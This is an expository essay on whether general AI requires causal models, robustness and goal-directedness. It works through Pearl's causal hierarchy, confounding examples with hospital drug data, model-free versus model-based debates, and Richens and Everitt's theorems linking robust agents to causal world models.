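# Causal understanding, robustness and goal-directed behaviour as requirements for general AI

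## The three capacities and the claim that general AI needs them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means a single machine system with roughly the breadth of human intelligence, one that can take on many different problems in many settings, including problems its makers did not foresee. Researchers disagree about how to define it and what it would take to build. One long-standing view is that any such system needs three capacities: it must understand cause and effect, keep working when its surroundings change, and pursue goals. People who hold this view tend to argue for the three together because each appears to depend on the others. For example, a machine that can tell causes from coincidences can work out how to reach its goal in a place it has never seen. Other researchers reject this view or the engineering advice that usually comes with it.

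### One robot, three capacities

Suppose the makers of a household robot train it to boil water on a gas stove in one kitchen. In that kitchen, the left-hand knob opens the gas, a spark lights it, and a small red lamp on the panel glows whenever the burner is lit.

Causal understanding is a grasp of which things cause which. In the training kitchen, the lamp and the boiling water always go together, so a robot that has learned only this association can use the lamp to predict the boiling correctly every time. If somebody unscrews the bulb, the water still boils, because the flame heats it and the lamp does not. A robot with causal understanding predicts this. Unscrewing the bulb is an intervention, an outside change that sets or alters a variable. The accuracy of a system's predictions about interventions is a measure of its causal understanding. These predictions are based on a causal model,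 which describes which variables influence which, and how strongly, and lets one compute the effects of interventions.

Robustness is, roughly, the ability to keep performing well when conditions change. A robust robot can still boil water in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the knob may be on the right, the pan may be heavier, or the lamp may be missing. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use a distribution shift. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) distinguish changes to the environment from changes to the objective. Domain generalisation means achieving the same goal in a changed environment, such as boiling water on an unfamiliar stove. Task generalisation means achieving a new goal in the same environment, such as warming milk without letting it boil. A robot may be good at one and very bad at the other.

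Goal-directed behaviour is harder to define, because a system can produce an outcome without aiming at it, as a kettle does when it boils water. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, define an agent as a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. Richens and Everitt add a test, which is whether the system would change its behaviour if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed. Suppose a fitter swaps the gas lines, so that the left knob now feeds a different burner, and tells the robot. A goal-directed robot would move the pan or turn another knob, while a machine that replays recorded movements would heat an empty burner.

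Numbers enter with the policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it observes, and the goal it has, into actions. A utility function scores the outcome: say 1 if the water boils within ten minutes and 0 if it does not. Regret is the shortfall against the best possible policy π* in the same situation,

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π],

where E[U | π] is the average utility that policy π earns. If the best policy boils the water in 95 tries out of 100 in the training kitchen and the robot manages 90, the robot's regret is 0.05. In a new kitchen where the best policy still manages 95 and the robot only 40, its regret is 0.55. During a gas cut the robot fails every time with zero regret, because no other policy would have done better. Robustness, then, is low regret under a stated set of distribution shifts. Anyone who claims it has to state the set: a robot that copes with every arrangement of knobs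 may fail at the first electric hob.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) measures goal-directed behaviour with a ratio, whereas regret is a difference. The agent receives a goal, which may consist of several steps in order or of alternatives. For every goal up to some number of steps, it must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The kitchen robot's equivalent would be to boil the water or tell the householder that the gas is off.

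Their paper is about what such an agent has to know about its surroundings. They call this a world model, meaning information that can be used to predict the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. Formally, it is an estimate, within a bounded error, of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), such as the chance that the burner is alight one second after the robot turns the knob. This kind of world model covers the effects of the robot's own actions, while a causal model also covers outside changes that the robot can't cause, such as a drop in gas pressure.

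### Four senses of "necessary"

The claim that general AI "needs" causal understanding can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement arises because some people defend one meaning while others attack another.

| Sense | Claim about the kitchen robot | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Nobody should call the robot generally intelligent unless it has the capacity | No observation; only a better definition |
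| Informational | Any robot that succeeds widely enough holds the information, wherever it came from and in whatever form | A widely successful robot that lacks the information |
| Architectural | Engineers must build in a component for the capacity, because training will not supply it | A robot that acquires the capacity through general-purpose training |
| Practical | A robot without the capacity could succeed, but only with far more data or time | A robot without it that learns equally fast |

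The claim can easily be true in one of these senses and false in another. A neural network that has practised in a million kitchens might acquire causal knowledge that nobody designed into it, which would make the informational claim true and the architectural claim false. Everitt and colleagues make a practical claim when they write that robust generalisation is "much easier" for agents with a causal model of their environment. This allows for agents that generalise robustly without such a model, but with more difficulty.

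### What the definitions of general intelligence include

The definitional sense is the quickest to check. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighing more. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over environments μ, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Goals are in the formula, as reward. Changed surroundings are there by implication, since the agent has to do well in a great many environments. Cause and effect are absent. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, a lawyer's preprint that surveys such definitions, calls this one capability-focused and agnostic about implementation, and that is the reason for the absence: the formula ranks agents by what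 they achieve and is silent on how.

According to Bakshi's summary, François Chollet (2019) measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, and he built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test it. His definition centres on coping with novelty and mentions neither goals nor causes. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) grade systems by depth and breadth of performance, and their scheme names none of the three capacities.

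Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, report near-unanimous agreement on several defining features of AGI. These include the flexible use of limited knowledge in entirely different contexts, and learning and action that are "autonomous and goal-driven". Their definition therefore includes two of the three capacities, robustness and goal-directed behaviour. They discuss causality separately, as one of four foundations that language models need to reach human-level general intelligence, along with embodiment, memory and symbol grounding.

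In the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) goes furthest in making robustness part of the definition of AGI. He defines AGI by axioms covering breadth, adaptivity, transfer, compositionality and robustness, all relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a performance measure and a resource budget. He then argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI, so robustness to every change is impossible. He also considers "human-level" inadequate as a one-line definition, because humans differ from one another and their competence is fitted to a narrow range of circumstances.

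None of these definitions includes causal understanding in general intelligence. Anyone who thinks general AI needs it therefore has to argue for that claim, normally by showing that robustness or broad goal-directed competence requires causal understanding.

### The case for causal models

The idea goes back to the early decades of AI. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) traces it to John McCarthy's 1959 paper on programs with common sense and to Terry Winograd's 1971 program, which kept an internal, updatable model of a set of stacked blocks and reasoned over it. Neural networks later began to do well with no explicit model of anything, so defenders of models needed to say what these networks were missing.

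Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a formal answer in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He sorts questions into three levels: what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, what would happen if somebody acted, and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, sales records alone cannot show what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises happened under different conditions. Pearl argues that almost all machine learning stays on the lowest level because it fits patterns to observed data, and he concludes that human-level AI cannot emerge solely from "model-blind" learning. The same argument applies to robustness. Associations do not reveal which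 mechanism a change in the environment has altered, so a machine that has only associations cannot tell which of them still hold.

Pearl's argument depends heavily on the premise about machines, which fits a system that learns from passive recordings but fits the kitchen robot poorly. The robot turns knobs and registers what follows, and Pearl grants that children and AI planners learn about interventions by acting. His argument supports the claim that a system needs information beyond associations to answer questions about untried actions. His recommendation to equip learning machines with tools for causal reasoning concerns their architecture, and it further assumes that the machines would not acquire such tools in training.

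*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on how quickly people learn. One of its two main cases is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from the screen's pixels and the game score which actions lead to the highest score, had equalled or beaten a professional player on 29 of 49 Atari games. At Frostbite it reached less than a tenth of the professional's score after about 924 hours of play, while the professional had practised for about two hours. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but after two hours of play the 83% variant was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. In an informal trial, two of the authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the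 professional within 15 to 20 minutes.

Lake and colleagues' explanation is that people quickly build a causal model of the game (what the objects are, what they do to each other, what the player is supposed to achieve) and plan with it. With little or no retraining, they can use the same model to pursue other goals, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or dying as fast as possible. Lake and colleagues expected the DQN to fail if anyone changed its goal or even the colours on the screen. On this account, one causal model yields both task generalisation and domain generalisation, which makes the paper a natural source for the belief that the three capacities belong together.

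A reviewer objected that people come to Frostbite with years of experience of similar problems, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. But this difference in experience also means that the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of causal models. And the variant that reached 96% did so by model-free learning, given enough hours. Lake and colleagues address only AI modelled on human cognition, and they take no position on whether the ingredients are innate or learned. They make a practical claim about learning quickly from little data and do not extend it to every possible general AI.

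Marcus makes the strongest architectural claim of the three. He holds that systems without detailed, structured internal models of the world will never be robust, and that robustness requires abstract and often causal knowledge. He uses "robust artificial intelligence" to mean AI that can apply what it knows to a wide range of problems systematically and reliably, as one would expect of an ordinary adult. He considers this a more modest aim than AGI and a step towards it, so his argument applies to AGI only if AGI has to be robust.

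Part of Marcus's evidence is a small 1998 experiment in which he trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but when given the odd number 1111, it typically returned 1110. It had learned that the last digit is always 0, whereas a person would see at once that the rule is to copy every digit. His other evidence comes from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. When given a sentence to continue about good ways to light a fire, it once produced advice to cover the fuse with a dry cotton ball. Marcus imagines a domestic robot with knowledge of this quality spending hours on one fuse after another when a stove will not light.

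These failures show that two particular systems lacked the knowledge, but not that training could never supply it. Marcus offers his architectural claim as a "guess" that neural networks will not master causal knowledge without some innate constraint on how they represent and manipulate it. He expects most of the knowledge itself to be learned. He also allows that engineers might unknowingly build a network that manipulates symbols, and says that discovering this would be a victory for both camps. This concession moves his position some way towards the informational claim.

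### The case against building models in

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against this whole approach in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. According to a retrospective by Jordanous (2020), Brooks wanted to remove explicit representations and specially engineered test environments from robotics, and to build robots from layers of reactive behaviour that run independently of one another. Richens and colleagues summarise his reasoning as the idea that the world is its own best model. A kitchen robot built this way might have one layer that keeps its gripper out of the flame and another that turns down the gas when steam appears. It doesn't need to store the pan's location, because it can look for the pan, and a stored location could be out of date.

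Brooks's argument is good for the present state of the stove but weaker for the future, because looking at a knob does not reveal what turning it would do. A reactive robot must get that information from somewhere, even if only from the designer who decided which behaviour follows which signal. The argument is therefore stronger against explicit, built-in models than against the idea that a competent robot embodies the information in some form.

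Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. His objection in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) rests on the history of four areas of AI. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper and that search and learning keep improving with more of it, while hand-built knowledge helps at first but later gets in the way.

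Sutton names space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as things that designers should stop trying to build in. His argument plainly covers causation too, though he does not list it. It counts only against the architectural claim, because Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can", and such an agent could well discover what causes what. Cheap computation also partly weakens the practical claim. A robot with a faster chip can replay its memories more often, but it still cannot run ten thousand trials that each ruin a real stove.

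Marcus replied that Sutton's victories came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, and that open-ended problems are different, as when engineers had to improvise an air filter for the Apollo 13 spacecraft. In 2020 he could cite conversation and common sense as areas where sheer computation gave unreliable results. The range of problems that computation can handle has since grown a great deal, which favours Sutton. Mumuni and Mumuni still call the cognitive abilities of large language models "superficial and brittle", but they treat it as beyond doubt that these models can solve a wide range of complex problems that used to require human intelligence. The models gained this ability mainly through general-purpose training on very large and varied data, with no hand-built causal component.

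Model-free agents have had similar success in robotics and control. They learn a policy directly, without building an explicit model of their environment, whereas model-based agents learn a model and plan with it. Richens and colleagues cite four model-free systems from 2022 to 2024 that generalise across many tasks and environments, and they concede that such systems have largely supported Brooks's view. They add that accurate models of real environments are very hard to learn, and that a model-based agent can be no better than its model. Richens and Everitt give a theoretical reason to take the model-free approach seriously. Deep learning systems have many inductive biases (built-in tendencies to prefer some solutions over others), and in many practical settings these may be enough to find a low-regret policy without any causal knowledge.

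How much the success of model-free agents proves depends on what they have learned. The label "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained a system, not what it learned, and Richens and colleagues point to growing evidence that some of these agents form implicit world models and may even plan. If that is common, Brooks and Sutton can be right about engineering and the informational claim can also be true. The two papers by Richens and his co-authors address that claim with proofs. The 2024 theorems concern agents that keep regret low across a large set of changes to the environment, and the 2025 theorem concerns agents that achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an unchanging environment.

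## What a causal model says that a predictive model does not

A causal model contains information that even an accurate predictive model lacks, so it matters whether a robust agent must have a causal model, as Richens and Everitt argue. A predictive model amounts to a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values that the variables can take. One can use it to calculate any conditional probability, such as the chance that the water boils given that the lamp is on. But two causal models can imply the same joint distribution and still imply different outcomes when somebody turns a knob or prescribes a drug.

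### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. For the kitchen robot's stove, arrows run from the knob to the burner, from the burner to the lamp, and from the burner to the boiling water. No arrow joins the lamp to the water. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) points out that the knowledge in such a graph lies in its missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for a direct influence, while a missing arrow rules one out.

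If the graph includes every common cause of its variables, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents,

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. Probability theory alone allows many such products. For two variables, P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y) are the same number, so a predictive model can use either. In a causal model each factor has to describe a separate mechanism, one that somebody could change while the others carry on as before.

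The intervention do(X = x) removes the mechanism that normally sets X and puts the constant x in its place. To compute the result, one deletes the factor for X and keeps the rest. This is the truncated factorisation formula,

P(v | do(x)) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product taken over all variables outside X,

which applies to every v in which X has the value x. All other combinations have probability 0. Unscrewing the bulb deletes the factor for the lamp given the burner. The factor for boiling given the burner stays, so the prediction for the water does not change.

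Many real changes replace a variable's conditional distribution with a new one instead of forcing the variable to one value. Richens and Everitt call this a soft intervention. For example, a repairman might fit a cheap bulb that fails to light one time in ten.

### A drug that looks harmful and is not

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases. Its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 on the drug and 0.3 without it, mild patients with probability 0.9 and 0.7. If the numbers come out exactly at these rates, the hospital's records look like this:

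| Patients | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (0.50) | 100 | 30 (0.30) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 400 | 280 (0.70) |
| All | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 310 (0.62) |

In each group the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2. But over all patients, the treated recover less often than the untreated, because the doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, who were less likely to recover with or without it. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery that makes the two correlate even if the drug has no effect. If the drug were useless, 38% of the treated and 62% of the untreated would recover.

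The graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery, so the joint distribution is P(s)P(d | s)P(r | s, d). Deleting the factor for treatment and summing over severity gives the recovery rate under an intervention:

P(r | do(d)) = Σ P(s) P(r | s, d).

The observed rate is

P(r | d) = Σ P(s | d) P(r | s, d).

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The observed rate weights severe cases by their share of each treatment group, which is 0.8 for the treated and 0.2 for the untreated. The interventional rate weights them by their share of the whole population, which is 0.5. Statisticians call this reweighting "adjustment for severity".

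- Observed among the treated: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58
- Observed among the untreated: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62
- Drug for everyone: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- Drug for no one: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

An agent that must choose one rule for everybody and relies on the observed recovery rates withholds the drug, because the rate is 0.62 without it and 0.58 with it. Only 50% of patients then recover, whereas 70% would have if everyone had received the drug. The agent's regret is therefore 0.20, and it does worse than the doctors it learned from, who achieved 60%. Even with records from a million patients, the agent would know both observed rates to three decimal places and still withhold the drug.

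A second hospital has the same mix of patients and the same drug, but its doctors worry about side effects in weak patients and prescribe the other way round, to 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. The observed recovery rates become 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 among the treated and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 among the untreated. The recovery rate would still be 0.70 if every patient got the drug and 0.50 if none did, because the formula for the intervention does not contain the prescribing rates. An agent that learns from these records picks the right action but estimates that the drug adds 0.44 to the chance of recovery, when it adds 0.20. If the side effects were as bad as a 0.3 drop in the chance of recovery, the agent would again choose wrongly, this time by giving the drug.

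The change in prescribing is both a soft intervention on treatment and a distribution shift. A predictor trained on the overall rates at the first hospital is wrong by 0.24 for treated and untreated patients alike at the second, but the interventional rates do not change.

Whether to adjust depends on the graph, so adjusting by habit is not safe either. Suppose a coin toss decided who got the drug, and "severe" in the table meant high blood pressure on the day after treatment. All 1,000 records could be the same, but the drug would now be a cause of the blood pressure. P(s | d) would be the factor for blood pressure, so it would stay in the product when the factor for treatment is removed. The formula would then give the observed rates, 0.58 and 0.62. In this story the drug does harm on balance, because its side effect outweighs its benefit within each group. Deciding between the two stories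 requires knowing when the readings were taken, which the table does not record.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's three levels correspond to three kinds of probability. Association is P(r | d), the recovery rate among patients seen to take the drug. Pearl's example is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn from its receipts. Intervention is P(r | do(d)), the recovery rate if the hospital gave everyone the drug. A counterfactual is P(R₀ = 1 | D = 1, R = 0), the probability that a patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it. Here R₀ is the outcome the patient would have had with D set to 0. Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer them can also answer questions about interventions and observations.

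Machine learning methods differ in the kind of data they use. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) assigns supervised and unsupervised learning to the level of association. It assigns multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the reward, to the level of intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at that level too.

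Counterfactuals need a more detailed causal model than a graph with conditional probabilities. In a structural causal model, every variable is a function of its parents and of background factors U that the model leaves unexplained, and all the randomness comes from U. The counterfactual patient has the same background factors as the real one. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes the calculation in three steps: inferring the background factors from what actually happened (abduction), replacing the mechanism of the variable being changed with a constant (action), and computing the result with the background factors held fixed (prediction).

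In the drug example, the stated probabilities are not enough for this calculation. Trials on severe patients would show that 50 in 100 recover with the drug and 30 in 100 without it. The drug may help 20 in 100 and harm nobody, in which case a severe patient who took it and did not recover would not have recovered without it either. It may instead help 50 and harm 30, while the other 20 do not recover either way. Then 30 of the 50 treated patients who do not recover would have recovered without the drug, a probability of 0.6. No trial that gives each patient one treatment can distinguish these cases. A hospital can ignore the difference when choosing a rule for severe patients, but a court needs to know it to decide whether the drug injured a particular patient.

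Bareinboim and colleagues construct a hypothetical hospital whose records mislead in the opposite direction. Treated patients survive more often than untreated ones, 0.74 against 0.32, yet survival would be 0.25 if everyone took the drug and 0.40 if nobody did. The drug works only for people with a natural resistance to the disease. Only these people develop high blood pressure, and the doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients who have it. Because they specified the whole structural model, Bareinboim and colleagues can compute the counterfactuals, which show that the doctors chose their patients well. About 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, and about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died with it.

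### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps between the levels are the normal case. In their terms, a level collapses to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every other model that agrees with the given model on all lower-level probabilities also agrees with it on all higher-level ones. Complete knowledge of the lower level would then determine the higher level. Their result, the causal hierarchy theorem, is that the three levels remain distinct for almost any structural causal model.

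Two stoves can show the same association between burner and lamp but respond differently to an intervention. Suppose that on the first stove the burner's flame switches on the lamp, while on the second a light sensor opens the gas when the lamp glows. On both stoves, the burner and lamp are both on with probability 0.45, both off with probability 0.45, and mismatched in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.05. If somebody lights the burner with a match, the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 on the first stove. On the second, the lamp is on with probability 0.5, as it would have been anyway. A robot that has only watched the stoves therefore cannot tell which one it has.

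A rival model of this sort always exists. If any of the observed variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues can replace the true model with one in which a single hidden cause drives all of them and none affects any other. If the variables are independent, one may still affect another. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4, because a quarter of the patients recover only with treatment and the doctors never treat any of them. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states the result without the qualifier "almost", showing that associations never determine the effects of every intervention unless one makes assumptions.

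Two causal models can predict the same results for a randomised trial of a treatment and still disagree about what would have happened to a particular patient without it. Suppose one fair coin X decides whether a patient is treated (X = 1), and a second fair coin U represents a hidden trait of the patient. In the first model, recovery (Y = 1) is given by Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, Y = X XOR U, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, so the treatment helps every patient with U = 0 and harms every patient with U = 1. In both models, half of the treated and half of the untreated recover, and no observation or randomised trial of X and Y can tell the models apart. They differ about a patient who was treated and did not recover. In the first model, this patient must have U = 0 and would certainly not have recovered without treatment either. In the second,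 the patient must have U = 1 and would certainly have recovered without treatment, since 0 XOR 1 = 1.

In the theorem, "almost" means that the models in which any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero (Lebesgue measure zero) in a space with finitely many dimensions. Bareinboim and colleagues treat all structural models that agree on every counterfactual probability as one point in this space. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability 0 of showing a collapse, just as a random point in a square has probability 0 of falling exactly on a given line.

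This leaves room for exceptions, and real systems are not random draws. Ibeling and Icard give fully deterministic systems, which engineers try hard to build, as a simple exception. Each experiment on such a system has only one possible result, and the results of all the experiments together fix every counterfactual. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds another exception in the process by which a language model generates text. In that process, all three levels coincide for questions that condition only on the root variable, the one with no causes inside the system. The paper adds that the counterfactual and observational probabilities are equal but have different meanings. This result concerns the program as a causal system and does not bear on what the model has learned about causes in the outside world.

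The word also refers to the number of models, not the number of questions. In a typical model, lower-level data can answer some higher-level questions but not others. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* puts counterfactuals on the top level, and the share of treated patients who would have recovered without the drug is a counterfactual. A trial at the first hospital would still settle it. Suppose the trial shows that 500 of the 1,000 patients would recover if nobody took the drug. If 310 of these are patients who in fact went without it, the other 190 must be among the 500 treated patients, so the share is 38%.

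Ibeling and Icard show that one cannot escape the theorem by finding evidence that a collapse has occurred, at least for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. They prove that no assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions can be verified statistically, even with unlimited samples from every conceivable experiment. Knowing the order in which the variables occur does not change this.

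### From records to effects

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes its subject as the science of the consequences of interventions, and says that it needs assumptions beyond those used to analyse associations. The most familiar is a causal graph. If the graph is correct and includes every common cause, the truncated factorisation formula gives the effect of any intervention from observational data. Every effect is then identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely.

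Bareinboim and colleagues warn that real cases seldom meet this condition. Suppose the first hospital never recorded severity. Its records show that 290 of 1,000 patients took the drug and recovered, and that 500 did not take it. If those 500 had taken the drug, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered. Without further assumptions, the recovery rate if everyone took the drug could be anything from 0.29 to 0.79, and by the same reasoning the rate if no one took it could be anything from 0.31 to 0.81. The records therefore do not show whether the drug helps or harms patients overall. A correct causal graph showing that a hidden factor affects both treatment and recovery does not settle this, because many models fit both the graph and the records but differ in the drug's effect.

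A causal effect can sometimes be computed even when there are hidden causes. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), each valid when certain paths are absent from the graph. Other researchers later proved the rules complete, meaning that if no sequence of them turns an effect into a formula over the available data, the effect is not identifiable from the graph and the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graph in which unrecorded causes link an early variable W to both the treatment and the outcome, and adjusting for W does not remove the bias. The rules still give a formula for the effect because another recorded variable lies between W and the treatment.

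The theorem is about what data determine when nobody assumes anything about how they arose. A learner may have such assumptions from its designers or its architecture, and if they are true, they can settle what the data leave undetermined. The theorem therefore supports a narrower conclusion about AI than some people draw from it. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that any system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted" to the level of association, and he includes virtually all current large language models. He acknowledges the role of assumptions, however, by saying that the step to interventions is impossible "without supplementary causal knowledge". It is also doubtful that language models learn only from observations in the relevant sense, since their training texts include reports of experiments.

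The theorem gives the informational claim some support by formalising Pearl's point that questions about interventions cannot be answered from associations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more data from the same level nor more computing time can supply the missing information. This limits Sutton's argument from the falling cost of computation, although the discovering agents he has in mind could get that information by acting. The theorem does not favour any architecture or establish that an agent must answer such questions to perform well, and in some settings an agent plainly does not have to.

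### When prediction is enough

Randomised actions are the clearest case where seeing and doing give the same result. If the doctors toss a coin for each patient, severity no longer affects treatment, so P(s | d) equals P(s) and the two formulas agree. The hospital's records would then show recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.50, and an agent could use them to choose correctly without a graph. The coin can be biased, as long as severe and mild patients have the same chance of getting the drug. A robot that tries the knobs at random has the same advantage over one that watches a cook, because a cook usually has a reason for turning a knob.

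Without randomisation, prediction is still enough if nothing influences both the action and the outcome, or if the agent observes everything that does. An agent that knows each patient's severity can compare 0.5 with 0.3 and 0.9 with 0.7, and it will rightly treat everyone. This only works because severity comes before treatment. In the blood-pressure version, an agent that made the same comparison would give everyone a drug that does more harm than good. Choosing the right variables to compare on takes some causal knowledge, which the agent's designers may have supplied without thinking of it as causal.

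A system that only makes forecasts, in conditions that never change, doesn't need a causal model. For an insurer who wants to know how many of the first hospital's treated patients will recover, the right figure is 0.58, not 0.70. But acting on a forecast can make it wrong. If the hospital's manager reads that untreated patients do better and tells the doctors to stop prescribing the drug, the recovery rate among untreated patients falls from 0.62 to 0.50.

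## Why coping with many changes in the world requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt study an agent that has to do well after many different changes to its environment, unlike a forecaster in unchanging conditions. They prove that anyone who knows what such an agent would do after each change can work out a causal model of the environment from its choices. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

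The two stoves that look alike to an observer show why one might expect this. On both, burner and lamp agree 90% of the time, but the burner controls the lamp on the first and the lamp controls the burner on the second. Suppose the robot sees only the lamp and scores 1 for guessing correctly whether the burner is on. A repairman then reverses the lamp's wiring, so that it glows when it would have been dark and vice versa, and tells the robot. On the first stove, a glowing lamp now means that the burner is probably off. On the second, it still means that the burner is probably on, because the lamp still controls the burner. A robot that keeps guessing that the burner matches the lamp is right 90% of the time on the second stove but only 10% of the time on the first, where its regret is 0.8.

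The robot could not have learned which kind of stove it had from watching it before the repair or from the repairman's message. If the robot still guesses well after the repair, its policy reflects the direction of the arrow between burner and lamp, whether the robot discovered that direction by experiment, got it from its designers or was lucky.

Earlier theories did not establish that every robust agent needs a causal model. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's transportability theory specifies when a conclusion from one population carries over to another. For example, a third hospital might use the same drug but have 90% severe cases. If only the mix of patients differs, the recovery rate there if everyone took the drug would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, and no new trial is needed to find it. The theory gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such transfers, but only for a reasoner whose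 assumptions all consist of full or partial knowledge of a causal model. Neural networks also have other kinds of inductive bias, so using the theory to conclude that agents need causal models would be what Richens and Everitt call "proof by assumption".

The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function can be trivial. Many people take the theorem to mean that every good controller must have a model of the system it controls.

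### A decision, a utility and a set of changes

The setting is a causal influence diagram, a causal graph whose nodes are environment variables, a decision D and a utility U. Arrows into D show what the agent observes before it decides. The environment variables include all their common causes, but the agent may observe only a few of these variables and may not know the graph.

A change to the environment is a local intervention, which replaces each value v of a variable with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable in the model. The new conditional probabilities are

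P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), summed over all v′ with f(v′) = v,

where σ stands for the intervention and pa for the values of the variable's parents. If f is constant, this is the familiar do(V = v). Moving every object in an image two pixels to the left is a local intervention, and so is reversing the lamp. Richens and Everitt restrict themselves to changes of this kind because others make sense only for some graphs. If Y causes X, for instance, nobody can make Y depend on X without creating a loop, so an agent that doesn't know the graph could not even interpret such a change.

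The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which one local intervention happens with probability p₁, another with probability p₂, and so on. For example, adding random noise to a sensor is a mixture of many small translations. Mixtures of interventions that fix every variable can produce any joint distribution over the environment variables. The permitted changes also include hiding some of the agent's observations, but they exclude changes to the goal, new variables, and selection effects, such as a hospital starting to keep records only of patients who return.

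For each change σ, the agent supplies a policy π_σ(d | pa_D), where pa_D is what the agent observes. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

The theorems make two assumptions about the task. One is that the decision is unmediated, meaning that it does not affect the utility through the environment. This holds for a robot that guesses whether the burner is on, because its guess does not affect the burner, but not for a robot that turns the knob.

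The other assumption is domain dependence, which means that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment variables. Without this assumption, an agent could sometimes be robust without learning a causal model of its environment. The example of the drug at the first hospital violates the assumption if only severity can change. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 for both severe and mild patients, so a doctor who treats everybody has zero regret whatever the mix of patients, and doesn't need to know what makes patients severely ill.

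### What an optimal agent's choices reveal

Theorem 1 is about agents with zero regret. For almost all influence diagrams that satisfy the two assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution over all ancestors of the utility. A variable is an ancestor of another if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. The chain may run through the decision, so for the robot at the first stove, the lamp is an ancestor of the utility simply because the robot looks at it. Gas pressure is also an ancestor, even if the robot has no gauge.

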